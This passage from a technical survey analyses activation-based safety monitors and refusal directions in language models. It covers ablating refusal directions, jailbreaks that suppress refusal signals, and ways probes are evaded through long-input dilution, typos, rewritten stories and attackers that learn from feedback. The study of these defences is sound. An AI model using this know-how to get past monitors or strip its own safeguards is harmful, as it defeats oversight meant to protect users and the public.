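We can also treat the model's own refusal as a first check and the monitor as a second, each with a margin of 1.6. If the monitor uses the refusal direction, the cosine between the two checks is 1, so the attacker still needs a shift of only 1.6, and the monitor mostly flags requests that the model would have declined anyway. If it uses the harmfulness direction, and the cosine is about 0.1 as in Llama 2, an attacker who knows both directions needs a shift of 2.16, a modest increase of 35%. The gain is much larger against an attacker who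 doesn't know about the monitor, because a shift of 1.6 along the refusal direction lowers the harmfulness score by only 0.16.

The suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues fits this account. They chose the suffix to defeat refusal, not to avoid a monitor, but it suppressed the refusal signal and so would probably have evaded a probe on that direction too. Random strings of the same length left the signal high. Arditi and colleagues also note that Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such suffixes did not much change a separate representation of harmfulness.

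### How separate the two signals are

The case for monitoring harmfulness depends on models representing it separately from refusal. Besides the steering experiments described above, Zhao and colleagues examined harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused and harmful ones it had wrongly accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last formatting token they grouped by whether the model refused. For comparison with the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues also report that individual requests the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those it accepted averaged −0.14.

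The separation between harmfulness and refusal shows in the results of their monitor, Latent Guard, which reads harmfulness. It flagged 91% to 100% of the requests that had used an adversarial suffix to get past refusal in the three models. It also correctly passed 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which a monitor on refusal would tend to flag. The suffixes only had to overcome refusal, so these results show how the two signals diverge under oblivious attack.

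The angle between the two directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it layer by layer in *HARC*. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. A developer who trained a harmfulness probe at the middle of Llama could end up measuring much the same thing as a refusal probe would.

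Chua and colleagues then compared successful jailbreaks of three existing kinds, from attackers who could only send text and had no monitor to avoid. In a late layer of Llama, the results were mixed:

| Kind of jailbreak | Refusal signal in the request | Harmfulness signal in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Suppressed | High |
| Automatic rewording | Present | Below that of harmless requests |
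| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

In Qwen, the first two kinds kept moderate to high values on both signals, and only the code disguise looked harmless. A harmfulness probe on the request would thus have a good chance of catching some jailbreaks but little chance of catching others. The reworded requests are also a problem for any simple account of refusal, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

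These cases show a weakness in the argument that harmfulness is the safer signal. A model must know the subject to write harmful instructions, but it does not need to have judged the request harmful. The harmfulness direction is therefore only a stand-in for the direction u that the behaviour depends on. A probe for the subject matter would be closer to u, but it would also flag students and professionals who ask about the subject for ordinary reasons.

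Checking the reply may work better than checking the request. Chua and colleagues also extracted a harmfulness direction from the opening tokens of replies. At the point in the reply where each kind of jailbreak gave its strongest signal, the persona and rewording jailbreaks registered as strongly harmful in both models, much like ordinary harmful replies, while the code disguise registered moderately. The reply has to contain what the attacker wants even if the question is disguised, so its signal is more closely tied to the behaviour. A monitor that relies on this signal must be able to stop a reply partway through. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which directions mattered, so it is unknown how much of the signal would remain if someone tried to lower it.

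### From shifted activations to text

The attacker in the toy example can put an activation anywhere, whereas a chat user can only choose tokens, and each choice changes many activations together. A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues gives some idea of how much a restriction lengthens the shortest shift. If the attacker can move only within a random m-dimensional subspace, the shortest shift is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. With one dimension in a hundred available, it is about ten times as long, so 1.6 becomes 16. But text does not confine an attacker to a random subspace, and changes of wording clearly move activations along w, because the developer found w by comparing the activations of real requests.

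An early attempt to measure the difference between controlling activations and controlling text came from Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. The attacker had white-box access to models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters and could change the activations of the first few tokens of the input without any limit on size. The goal was to make the model continue with an exact string of random tokens, and Fort recorded the longest string that succeeded half the time. Its length grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

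longest string = κ × number of tokens controlled

An attacker who controlled a single token's activations could dictate κ tokens of output, where κ was about 24 in a model of 70 million parameters and more than 100 in one of 1.4 billion. The string shortened in proportion when the attacker could alter only some of the entries in each activation, so a quarter of the entries allowed a string about a quarter as long. Across the Pythia family of research models, the attacker had to control roughly 15 to 25 bits of activation for each bit of output.

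Fort also attacked the 70-million-parameter model through text, by replacing input tokens. Forcing one output token took about eight input tokens, whereas controlling 1/24 of one token's activations had been enough, so control over activations was about 200 times as powerful per token. Fort attributes most of the gap to the number of choices available, since a token is one of about 50,000 items, while an activation in that model has 512 adjustable numbers. On this view, converting text into tokens is a strong defence. It protects less in systems that insert images or retrieved documents directly as activations, where an attacker may come closer to the control that the toy example assumes.

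These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, no monitor was running, and forcing an exact string is a different task from obtaining a useful harmful answer. The experiments still show why the shift lengths above can't be used to estimate how hard an attack through text would be. A shift of 3.67 is about 2.3 times as long as one of 1.6, but that doesn't imply that the wording for it takes 2.3 times as long to find, or that suitable wording exists.

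The model's later layers are non-linear, so an equal shift can have a large effect on one request and a small one on another, and no single direction u is likely to capture everything an answer depends on. The boundary is flat only at the probe's layer and is curved at the input and at earlier layers. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to boundaries with small enough curvature, and their estimates matched experiments on image classifiers, but those results do not cover language models. Long shifts are also risky for the attacker because they can push activations into regions that ordinary text never produces, where the model may stop giving coherent answers.

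The attacker also needs an answer that is still useful, which the toy example represents as a fixed component along u. In practice usefulness comes in degrees, so an attacker might accept a vaguer answer in exchange for a lower score, or split the task so that no single request needs much of what the probe detects. The first option allows a shift shorter than 1.6/sin θ, because the component along u no longer has to stay fixed. The calculation does not apply to the second, because a probe that scores each request separately does not score the task as a whole.

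## One direction or several: how much of the behaviour a known direction carries

The calculations above assumed that a harmful answer depends on a single direction. Arditi and colleagues similarly described their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. If refusal also depends on other directions, a defender who protects only the known one may leave attackers other ways to switch refusal off. The other directions could also act as backups, in which case an attacker who removes the known one gains little. Later experiments support both possibilities, though in different models.

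### Concept cones

The difference between two averages is always a single direction, so this method can't reveal any others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by having a program adjust a random vector until it met two requirements. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They had full access to chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the directions they found suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average.

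They then searched for several vectors at once, all at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them to work as a refusal direction too:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

Wollschläger and colleagues use the term "concept cone" for the region that these mixtures fill. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two vectors. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the second point requires subtracting b₂, which could work against refusal.

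The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone they tested, ablated each direction, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions had little effect, and this happened fastest in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Five is therefore the dimension of the largest cones reported, not a count of separate mechanisms. The search may also have favoured similar directions, because the example answers that guided it came from models already altered along the difference in means.

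### Why right angles are not enough

Two directions at right angles don't interfere with each other within one layer. If r·v = 0 and v has length 1, ablating v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x

Later layers can still connect two directions that are at right angles. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), with one entry for each direction, and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second, which becomes 3.5. Ablating the first direction changes the activation to (0, 2), so the second entry stays at 2 after that layer, 1.5 lower than it would have been.

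Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and ablated each one separately while the model processed 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. A developer therefore can't assume that directions at right angles to each other control refusal independently. The √k rule for several probes has a similar limit, because an attacker who shifts the activations at an early layer may lower the scores of several later probes at once.

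The study proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. A search found several such directions. Those found later tended to suppress refusal less, but all suppressed it more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added to the ablation, and ablating four or more gave a higher rate than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. This additive effect is the study's best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but it comes from one small model.

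Text in the prompt can also change a model's activations along these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues, who had white-box access and no monitor to avoid, found additions to harmful requests that strongly suppressed one of the independent directions, and 36% of the requests then succeeded. They chose the additions partly to encourage compliance in general, so the suppression may not have caused all of these successes.

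### Larger models that keep refusing

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed increasing numbers of refusal directions from four Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering, and from the older Qwen2.5 7B, which does not. This corresponds to a white-box attacker who can edit the weights. Other language models judged the answers and counted a success only if the tested model agreed to help and gave harmful information.

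| Model | Attack success, unedited | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction defeated refusal most of the time in the smaller models but not in the two largest. In those two, removing the difference-in-means direction did no better, succeeding 7% of the time at 8B and 6% at 14B. Removing up to ten random directions didn't change their refusal rates, so general damage from the editing doesn't explain why removing further directions helped.

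Size alone is unlikely to explain the resistance, because Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3's training may matter more, but Winninger tested no large model from another family. The number of directions an attacker needs also depends on the search method. At 8B, Winninger's method succeeded 73% of the time with five directions, compared with 34% for the cone search and 37% for a method that groups requests by topic.

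The 14B result remains unexplained. The model's refusal might involve many more directions, or the method might have found the wrong ones. The edited model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, so some of its failures may have been poor answers rather than refusals. Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem, because changing the judge's instructions can change the scores.

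### One control, several signals

These two studies imply that having several directions can either hurt or help a defender. In the models with concept cones, ablating any one of many directions could defeat refusal, which gives attackers more targets. In Qwen3 8B, an attacker had to remove several directions together, which suggests that the extra ones served as backups.

Refusal appears simpler in studies of steering. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused and had little effect on whether it did. The paper also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into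 simpler features, and found that different refusals shared a core of features and also used others specific to a style or subject.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) compares refusals that come from safety training with refusals in general contexts, using one or several steering directions for each. According to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), one dimension was enough to steer the safety refusals, and even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove them all.

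These results could all be true if the model adds up several signals and refuses when the total is high enough. Suppose two models refuse whenever the total exceeds 4.

| | Signals on a harmful request | Total | Total without the largest signal | Total without the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Model A is only just above its threshold, so removing either of the larger signals stops it from refusing, as with the cones. Model B is well above its threshold and still refuses after losing its largest signal, as Qwen3 8B usually did. In both models, adding 5 to any one signal would make the model refuse a harmless request, so an experimenter who steers them would find what looks like a single control.

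One of Winninger's results counts against this account, which implies that adding any of the refusal directions should cause refusals. In Qwen3 8B, only the first direction clearly did so. The second caused some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Winninger doesn't know whether the cause is a mistake in the implementation or a misunderstanding of the geometry. The account would gain support if better-estimated directions in the same model all caused refusals when added and still had to be removed together.

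If the account is right, a defence that steers towards refusal may need only one direction. A developer who trains a model to keep refusing after someone removes the known direction would also have to allow for the other directions. A monitor's success depends less on how many directions control refusal than on whether the signal it measures is still present when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Signals that survive a jailbreak

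In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied this question in attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, they compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of those refused requests. Few jailbreaks worked, so about 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. For each head up to the middle of the model, the researchers measured how much its output contributed to the refusal direction.

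In each model, the jailbreaks suppressed the contributions of about 20 attention heads, mostly in the earliest layers, and strengthened those of a similar number, mostly in the middle layers. The difference came from the wording the jailbreaks added, since both groups of heads responded in much the same way to the words of the harmful request itself.

To test whether suppressing these heads makes the model comply, Yin and colleagues suppressed them directly on ordinary harmful requests. Suppressing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2, while suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. Suppressing a few of these heads can therefore defeat refusal, but real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

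During a jailbreak, the surviving signal across the heads in the middle and later layers averaged 56% of its strength on openly harmful requests in Llama 2, and 72% in Llama 3. The division of heads into groups depends on a cut-off. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the number of heads classed as strengthened in Llama 3 from 8 to 51.

These results qualify an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that a suffix could lower the refusal signal to the level seen on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues measured the signal in the whole activation, in a different and smaller model. If some heads still contribute to refusal while others work against it, a monitor that reads the heads separately could detect a jailbreak that a probe on the whole activation would miss.

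Yin and colleagues built such a detector, which combines the most informative components and needs no training. They tested it on ten public datasets that were half harmful and half harmless. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, averages the result over the harmful and harmless classes, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Across the models they tested, the detector's average score ranged from 0.75 in Llama 2 7B to 0.89 in Llama 3 8B. Treating the model's own refusals as flags scored 0.47 to 0.80, and WildGuard, a separate classifier trained for the task, scored 0.88.

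The detector performed unevenly on attacks. On one large attack benchmark, it scored 0.98 in Gemma 2B but only 0.65 in Llama 2. Gemma 2B's own refusals scored 0.27 on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, Llama 2's own refusals did slightly better than the detector.

Yin and colleagues describe the detector as having strong adversarial robustness, but they took the attacks from public benchmarks and existing jailbreak methods, which were designed to defeat refusal. The scores therefore apply only to attackers who do not know about the detector. An attacker who did know would try to lower the surviving signals too, and the study did not measure how difficult that would be. Half of the test requests were harmful, so the scores are also a poor guide to how many false alarms the detector would raise in a service where harmful requests are rare.

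### Paths through the model

Some researchers study circuits, groups of connected components that perform a task together, instead of directions. An attribution graph maps how internal features influence one another as a model processes a particular prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared the graphs for harmless prompts and attempted jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they changed the strongest paths through the graph (correlation 0.46), but the number of suppressed features did not predict success. This suggests that a jailbreak can route the computation around safety features that remain active, which would fit the surviving signals Yin and colleagues found.

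The evidence is too thin to base a defence on. It comes from 30 pairs of prompts with four successful attacks, and the changed paths could be a result of the model complying rather than the cause. Wagle and colleagues tried to restore refusal in those four cases by switching off the features that the attack had activated most, and failed every time. On 500 further pairs, the path measure was zero throughout because the two prompts in each pair had too little in common to compare.

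### How long a known direction stays useful

Developers replace their models often, so a known direction would soon lose its usefulness if each new version represented harmfulness differently. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which is further training on text written by a stronger model.

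The training set, XSTest, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising keywords. Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and moving them to the successors changed these figures by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. New probes trained on the distilled models scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the old ones.

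The probes kept working on the distilled models even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions about how the prompts spread out, an old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes after a rotation by an angle θ, or 82% at 35 degrees. The probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe measures only the component along its own direction, so part of the rotation may have happened in directions that don't affect its output. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, which suggests that distillation did not specifically disturb the representation of harmfulness.

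The thresholds transferred much less well, mainly from one set of prompts to another. When Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. An AUC can stay almost the same when all the scores rise or fall together, so a developer who checks only the AUC after an update could miss a large rise in false alarms.

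The rotations give a rough idea of how useful an attacker's knowledge would still be after an update, although nobody was trying to evade the probes in these tests. By the earlier calculation for a partly known direction, an attacker who pushed against the outdated direction would need a shift about 5% longer after a rotation of 17 degrees and 22% longer after one of 35 degrees. These percentages are approximate because Tsatsos measured the angles on rescaled activations. They still suggest that a developer can't count on an ordinary update to make a leaked direction useless.

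Knowing a direction therefore seems to stay useful to the developer and the attacker for about equally long across updates of this kind, but the developer also has to reset the threshold using labelled examples that resemble current traffic. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can aim for a lower score than necessary. The low recall on OR-Bench also suggests that an attacker might gain more from writing in a style missing from the training data than from knowing the direction.

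Knowing a direction from an earlier version of a model could be less useful after larger changes to the model. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some kinds of post-training give a model a distinct refusal mechanism, so a refusal direction may not last as long as a harmfulness direction. He also cites earlier work on deliberately backdoored models, in which a direction worked across models that shared a base model but not across models with different bases.

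Unrelated models may still represent refusal in similar ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a rigid rotation can align the refusal representations of models with different architectures. An attacker would need activations from both models to find that rotation, and with that access could calculate the second model's direction from scratch. An old vector may therefore become useless when a developer moves to a new base model, but this would significantly hinder only attackers who can't access the new model's activations.

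## Monitors that read activations: how they work and where they fail

The worked examples so far gave each request a single activation. A real request of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at every layer, and a monitor has to turn them into one decision. How it does this strongly affects which attacks it misses. Some failures happen without an attacker, because a request is very long or contains typos, and an attacker who knows about these failures can cause them on purpose.

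### From many activations to one decision

The developer first chooses which layer the monitor reads. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors that look for cyber-attack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by reading one layer halfway through the model. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) uses the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The choice matters because the measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that a harmfulness probe at the wrong layer may mostly measure refusal.

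The monitor then scores every token. A linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b, where hⱼ is the token's activation. Many of the Gemini probes pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so their decision boundaries can be curved.

Next, the monitor combines the n token scores into one number, S, and flags the request if S exceeds a threshold. Four rules for combining scores are common:

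| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | S = the largest sⱼ |
| Attention | S = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)] |
| Rolling window | S = the largest mean score of any w consecutive tokens |

In the attention rule, q is a vector that the developer trains along with the rest of the probe. Tokens whose activations point along q get more weight, and the weights add up to 1.

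Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens a score of −1 and harmful tokens a score of 5, and flags any request with S above zero. The rolling window covers 10 tokens. For the attention rule, q·h is 5 for tokens that score 5 and 0 for all others. The same ten harmful tokens then give very different results depending on what surrounds them:

| Request | Mean | Maximum | Attention | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
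| 20 tokens, 10 harmful in a row | 2.00 | 5 | 4.96 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful in a row | −0.94 | 5 | 2.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 tokens, 10 harmful in a row | −1.00 | 5 | −0.99 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful far apart | −0.94 | 5 | 2.60 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by mistake | −0.99 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.4 |

A monitor that averages a probe's scores across a text can miss a harmful request, because harmless text around the request pulls the average down. If the probe is linear, the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation. The attacker then faces the simplest geometry, a single flat boundary, and the earlier argument about such boundaries applies unchanged.

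Using the maximum token score avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as requests get longer. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a request of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so more than 99.9% of the time. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses harmful requests with milder wording.

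Attention means that dilution takes more harmless text, but it doesn't prevent it. Each harmful token in the example gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one, which is enough among 1,000 tokens but not among a million. The weights also depend on q, so text that gets a lot of weight but scores as harmless could reduce the weight on the other tokens.

A rolling window works on long inputs and is not triggered by a single stray token, but it misses harm spread over more text than the window covers. This matters in conversations where the user's purpose emerges gradually over several messages.

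Some monitors read only the activation at the last token of the user's message instead of combining scores. They rely on the model having already gathered the relevant information there, and they can fail if anything disturbs that activation.

### What the Gemini probes missed

Cyber-attack requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions about defending computers, and even routine programming requests. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They tested the probes on different material, including coding requests that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make long attacks, they inserted harmful requests at the beginning, near the end or at the end of large amounts of ordinary code. They also applied publicly known jailbreak methods to short harmful requests.

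The probe they selected for further work takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, then uses the highest average. They compared it with several other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to classify the text of each request.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
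|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, rolling window | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

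The results for long attacks closely match the invented example. The mean missed nearly all of them, attention missed most, and the maximum caught every one but flagged almost half of the harmless long requests. The moving average gives recent tokens the most weight, and its highest value over the request is used as the score. It flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, while the selected probe flagged 11.48%.

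Better training data can also solve the long-input problem. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The selected probe did about as well without any long training examples, but it missed 26.25% of conversations that became malicious over several turns. The mean linear probe missed 63.32% of those conversations.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear probes. On separate classification tasks, the same training set-up gave linear probes a median AUC of about 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached roughly 0.95 with standard logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. A better-trained linear probe might have caught more of the known jailbreaks, but it would probably still have missed the long attacks because it averages over hundreds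 of thousands of tokens.

The miss rates also depend on how heavily false alarms are weighted against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. When a false alarm counted fifty times as much, the same rolling-window design flagged 0.21% of short ordinary requests instead of 0.7%. But it missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%, and 69.61% of the rewritten attacks instead of 42.46%.

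The team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When the team repeated this selection in simulation, the leading designs clearly beat the linear probes but were statistically indistinguishable from one another. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier, though the team got its lowest error from a cascade of the two.

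### How adaptive the "adaptive red teaming" set was

The rewritten attacks in the table come from a set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For each short harmful request, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story that naturally included it. An automated judge then compared the target model's answer to the story with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A rewrite counted only if the target model's answer was at least as harmful, which excluded rewrites that had made the request harmless.

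Of the 431 requests in the test set, the mean linear probe missed 205 and the selected probe missed 183, so the design that dealt with long inputs and most known jailbreaks made little difference here. Unlike padding, a rewrite changes the wording of the attack itself, and a better way of combining scores cannot recover a signal that no token carries. Some signal evidently remained, because a version of the selected probe that took the maximum over tokens missed only 22.97% of the requests. It flagged 1.85% of the harmless long requests. Its results varied much more between training runs, so Kramár and colleagues did not select it.

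Every monitor faced the same fixed set of rewrites, each produced in one attempt. An adaptive attacker would see how a probe responded and try again. The rewriting model did not, so the set was not optimised in this way against the mean linear probe or the selected probe. While developing the set, however, the team improved the rewriting model's instructions, counting an attempt as successful only if it got past a monitor and drew a harmful answer. The improved instructions raised joint success from 20% to 26%. The paper does not identify that monitor, so the set may have been partly adapted to a related probe.

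These results therefore show how the probes handle disguised requests in general, but they are weaker evidence of how the probes would handle an attacker who studies a particular probe. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve.

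The team had also tried an attacker that received feedback over up to ten turns. It did no better than making the first attempt repeatedly, so the final set uses single attempts. However, a test of a different probe found that feedback from the monitor did help the attacker.

### An attacker that learns from the probe's decisions

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) tested a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an average AUC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data. The attackers were language models that knew in general terms what the probe was for but had no access to its weights, the activations or any gradients. After each batch of attempts, they learned which ones had fooled the probe, with brief reasons.

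The attackers had to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss and, as a separate task, low-stakes conversations that it would flag. GPT-5 judged which conversations were really high-stakes. The table gives each attacker's success rate in the first batch and in the second half of the batches.

| Attacker | Misses caused, first batch | Misses caused, later batches | False alarms caused, first batch | False alarms caused, later batches |
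|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

In Blandfort and Graham's tests, GPT-5 evaded the probe only 8% of the time in the first batch, but about eight times as often after feedback. GPT-OSS learned almost nothing from the same kind of feedback. A developer who tests a probe with only one attacking model could therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

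The successful attempts showed two patterns. The probe tended to miss serious matters described in a bland, procedural tone, such as a routine hospital notice about medication pumps. It also tended to flag fictional exercises that used the vocabulary of serious subjects, such as a class assignment to write a government briefing on a funding crisis. Both patterns suggest that the probe partly measured tone and vocabulary, which an attacker can easily change. This weakness was hard to see from the AUC of 0.91.

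Restricting the attacker to particular settings, such as medicine or finance, gave the probe only limited protection. In tests on Qwen3 8B, 76.2% of GPT-5's attempts to cause misses succeeded within five set scenarios, compared with 85.0% when it could choose any subject. Its success rate at causing false alarms fell much further, from 67.6% to 31.8%. One false alarm came from a question about whether it was safe to buy a $0.99 set of digital brushes whose licence contained alarming legal language. False alarms also matter for a monitor that blocks traffic, because an attacker who causes many of them could overload human reviewers or push the developer to raise the threshold.

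These rates come from deliberate attempts and do not measure how often the probe would fail on ordinary traffic. Blandfort and Graham also disagreed with some of the judge's labels. For instance, the judge rated a customer's trouble changing the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes. They tested only one concept and regard the results as preliminary.

A more important difference from a real attack is that the attacking model wrote both sides of each conversation. A chat user controls only their own messages, and the model under attack may refuse. This may help explain why feedback was so useful here but of little help in the Gemini experiments, where an attempt also had to draw a harmful answer. The attacking models and monitored concepts also differed, so the two studies do not establish how much feedback helps when both conditions apply.

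### Ordinary typing mistakes

If ordinary typos can disturb a probe, an attacker may not need to learn from its decisions. David and colleagues found that a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, while its length stayed roughly the same. In Llama, the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

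If R is the length of an activation, rotating it by an angle θ moves it a distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

For R = 10 and θ = 50 degrees, this distance is about 8.5. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w. The score usually changes by much less, since most of the movement may be at right angles to w. But even a modest change can push a borderline request below the threshold.

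The position of a typo matters most for a probe that reads only the end of the message. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the closing question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing the question mark with a slash, by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the final activations of unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees on average.

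To see how this affected detection, David and colleagues trained probes on 168,440 harmless and malicious prompts from 29 public datasets, then added an average of 3.3 small mistakes to each test prompt, mostly near the end. At a false positive rate of 1%, the recall of a linear probe reading the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only AUC would hardly have noticed the change. A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 percentage points of recall, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe, which suggests that the linear probe's weakness came from reading only the last token rather than from its simplicity.

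In a second test, every other word contained a typo. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | A few mistakes, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens, linear | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
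| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

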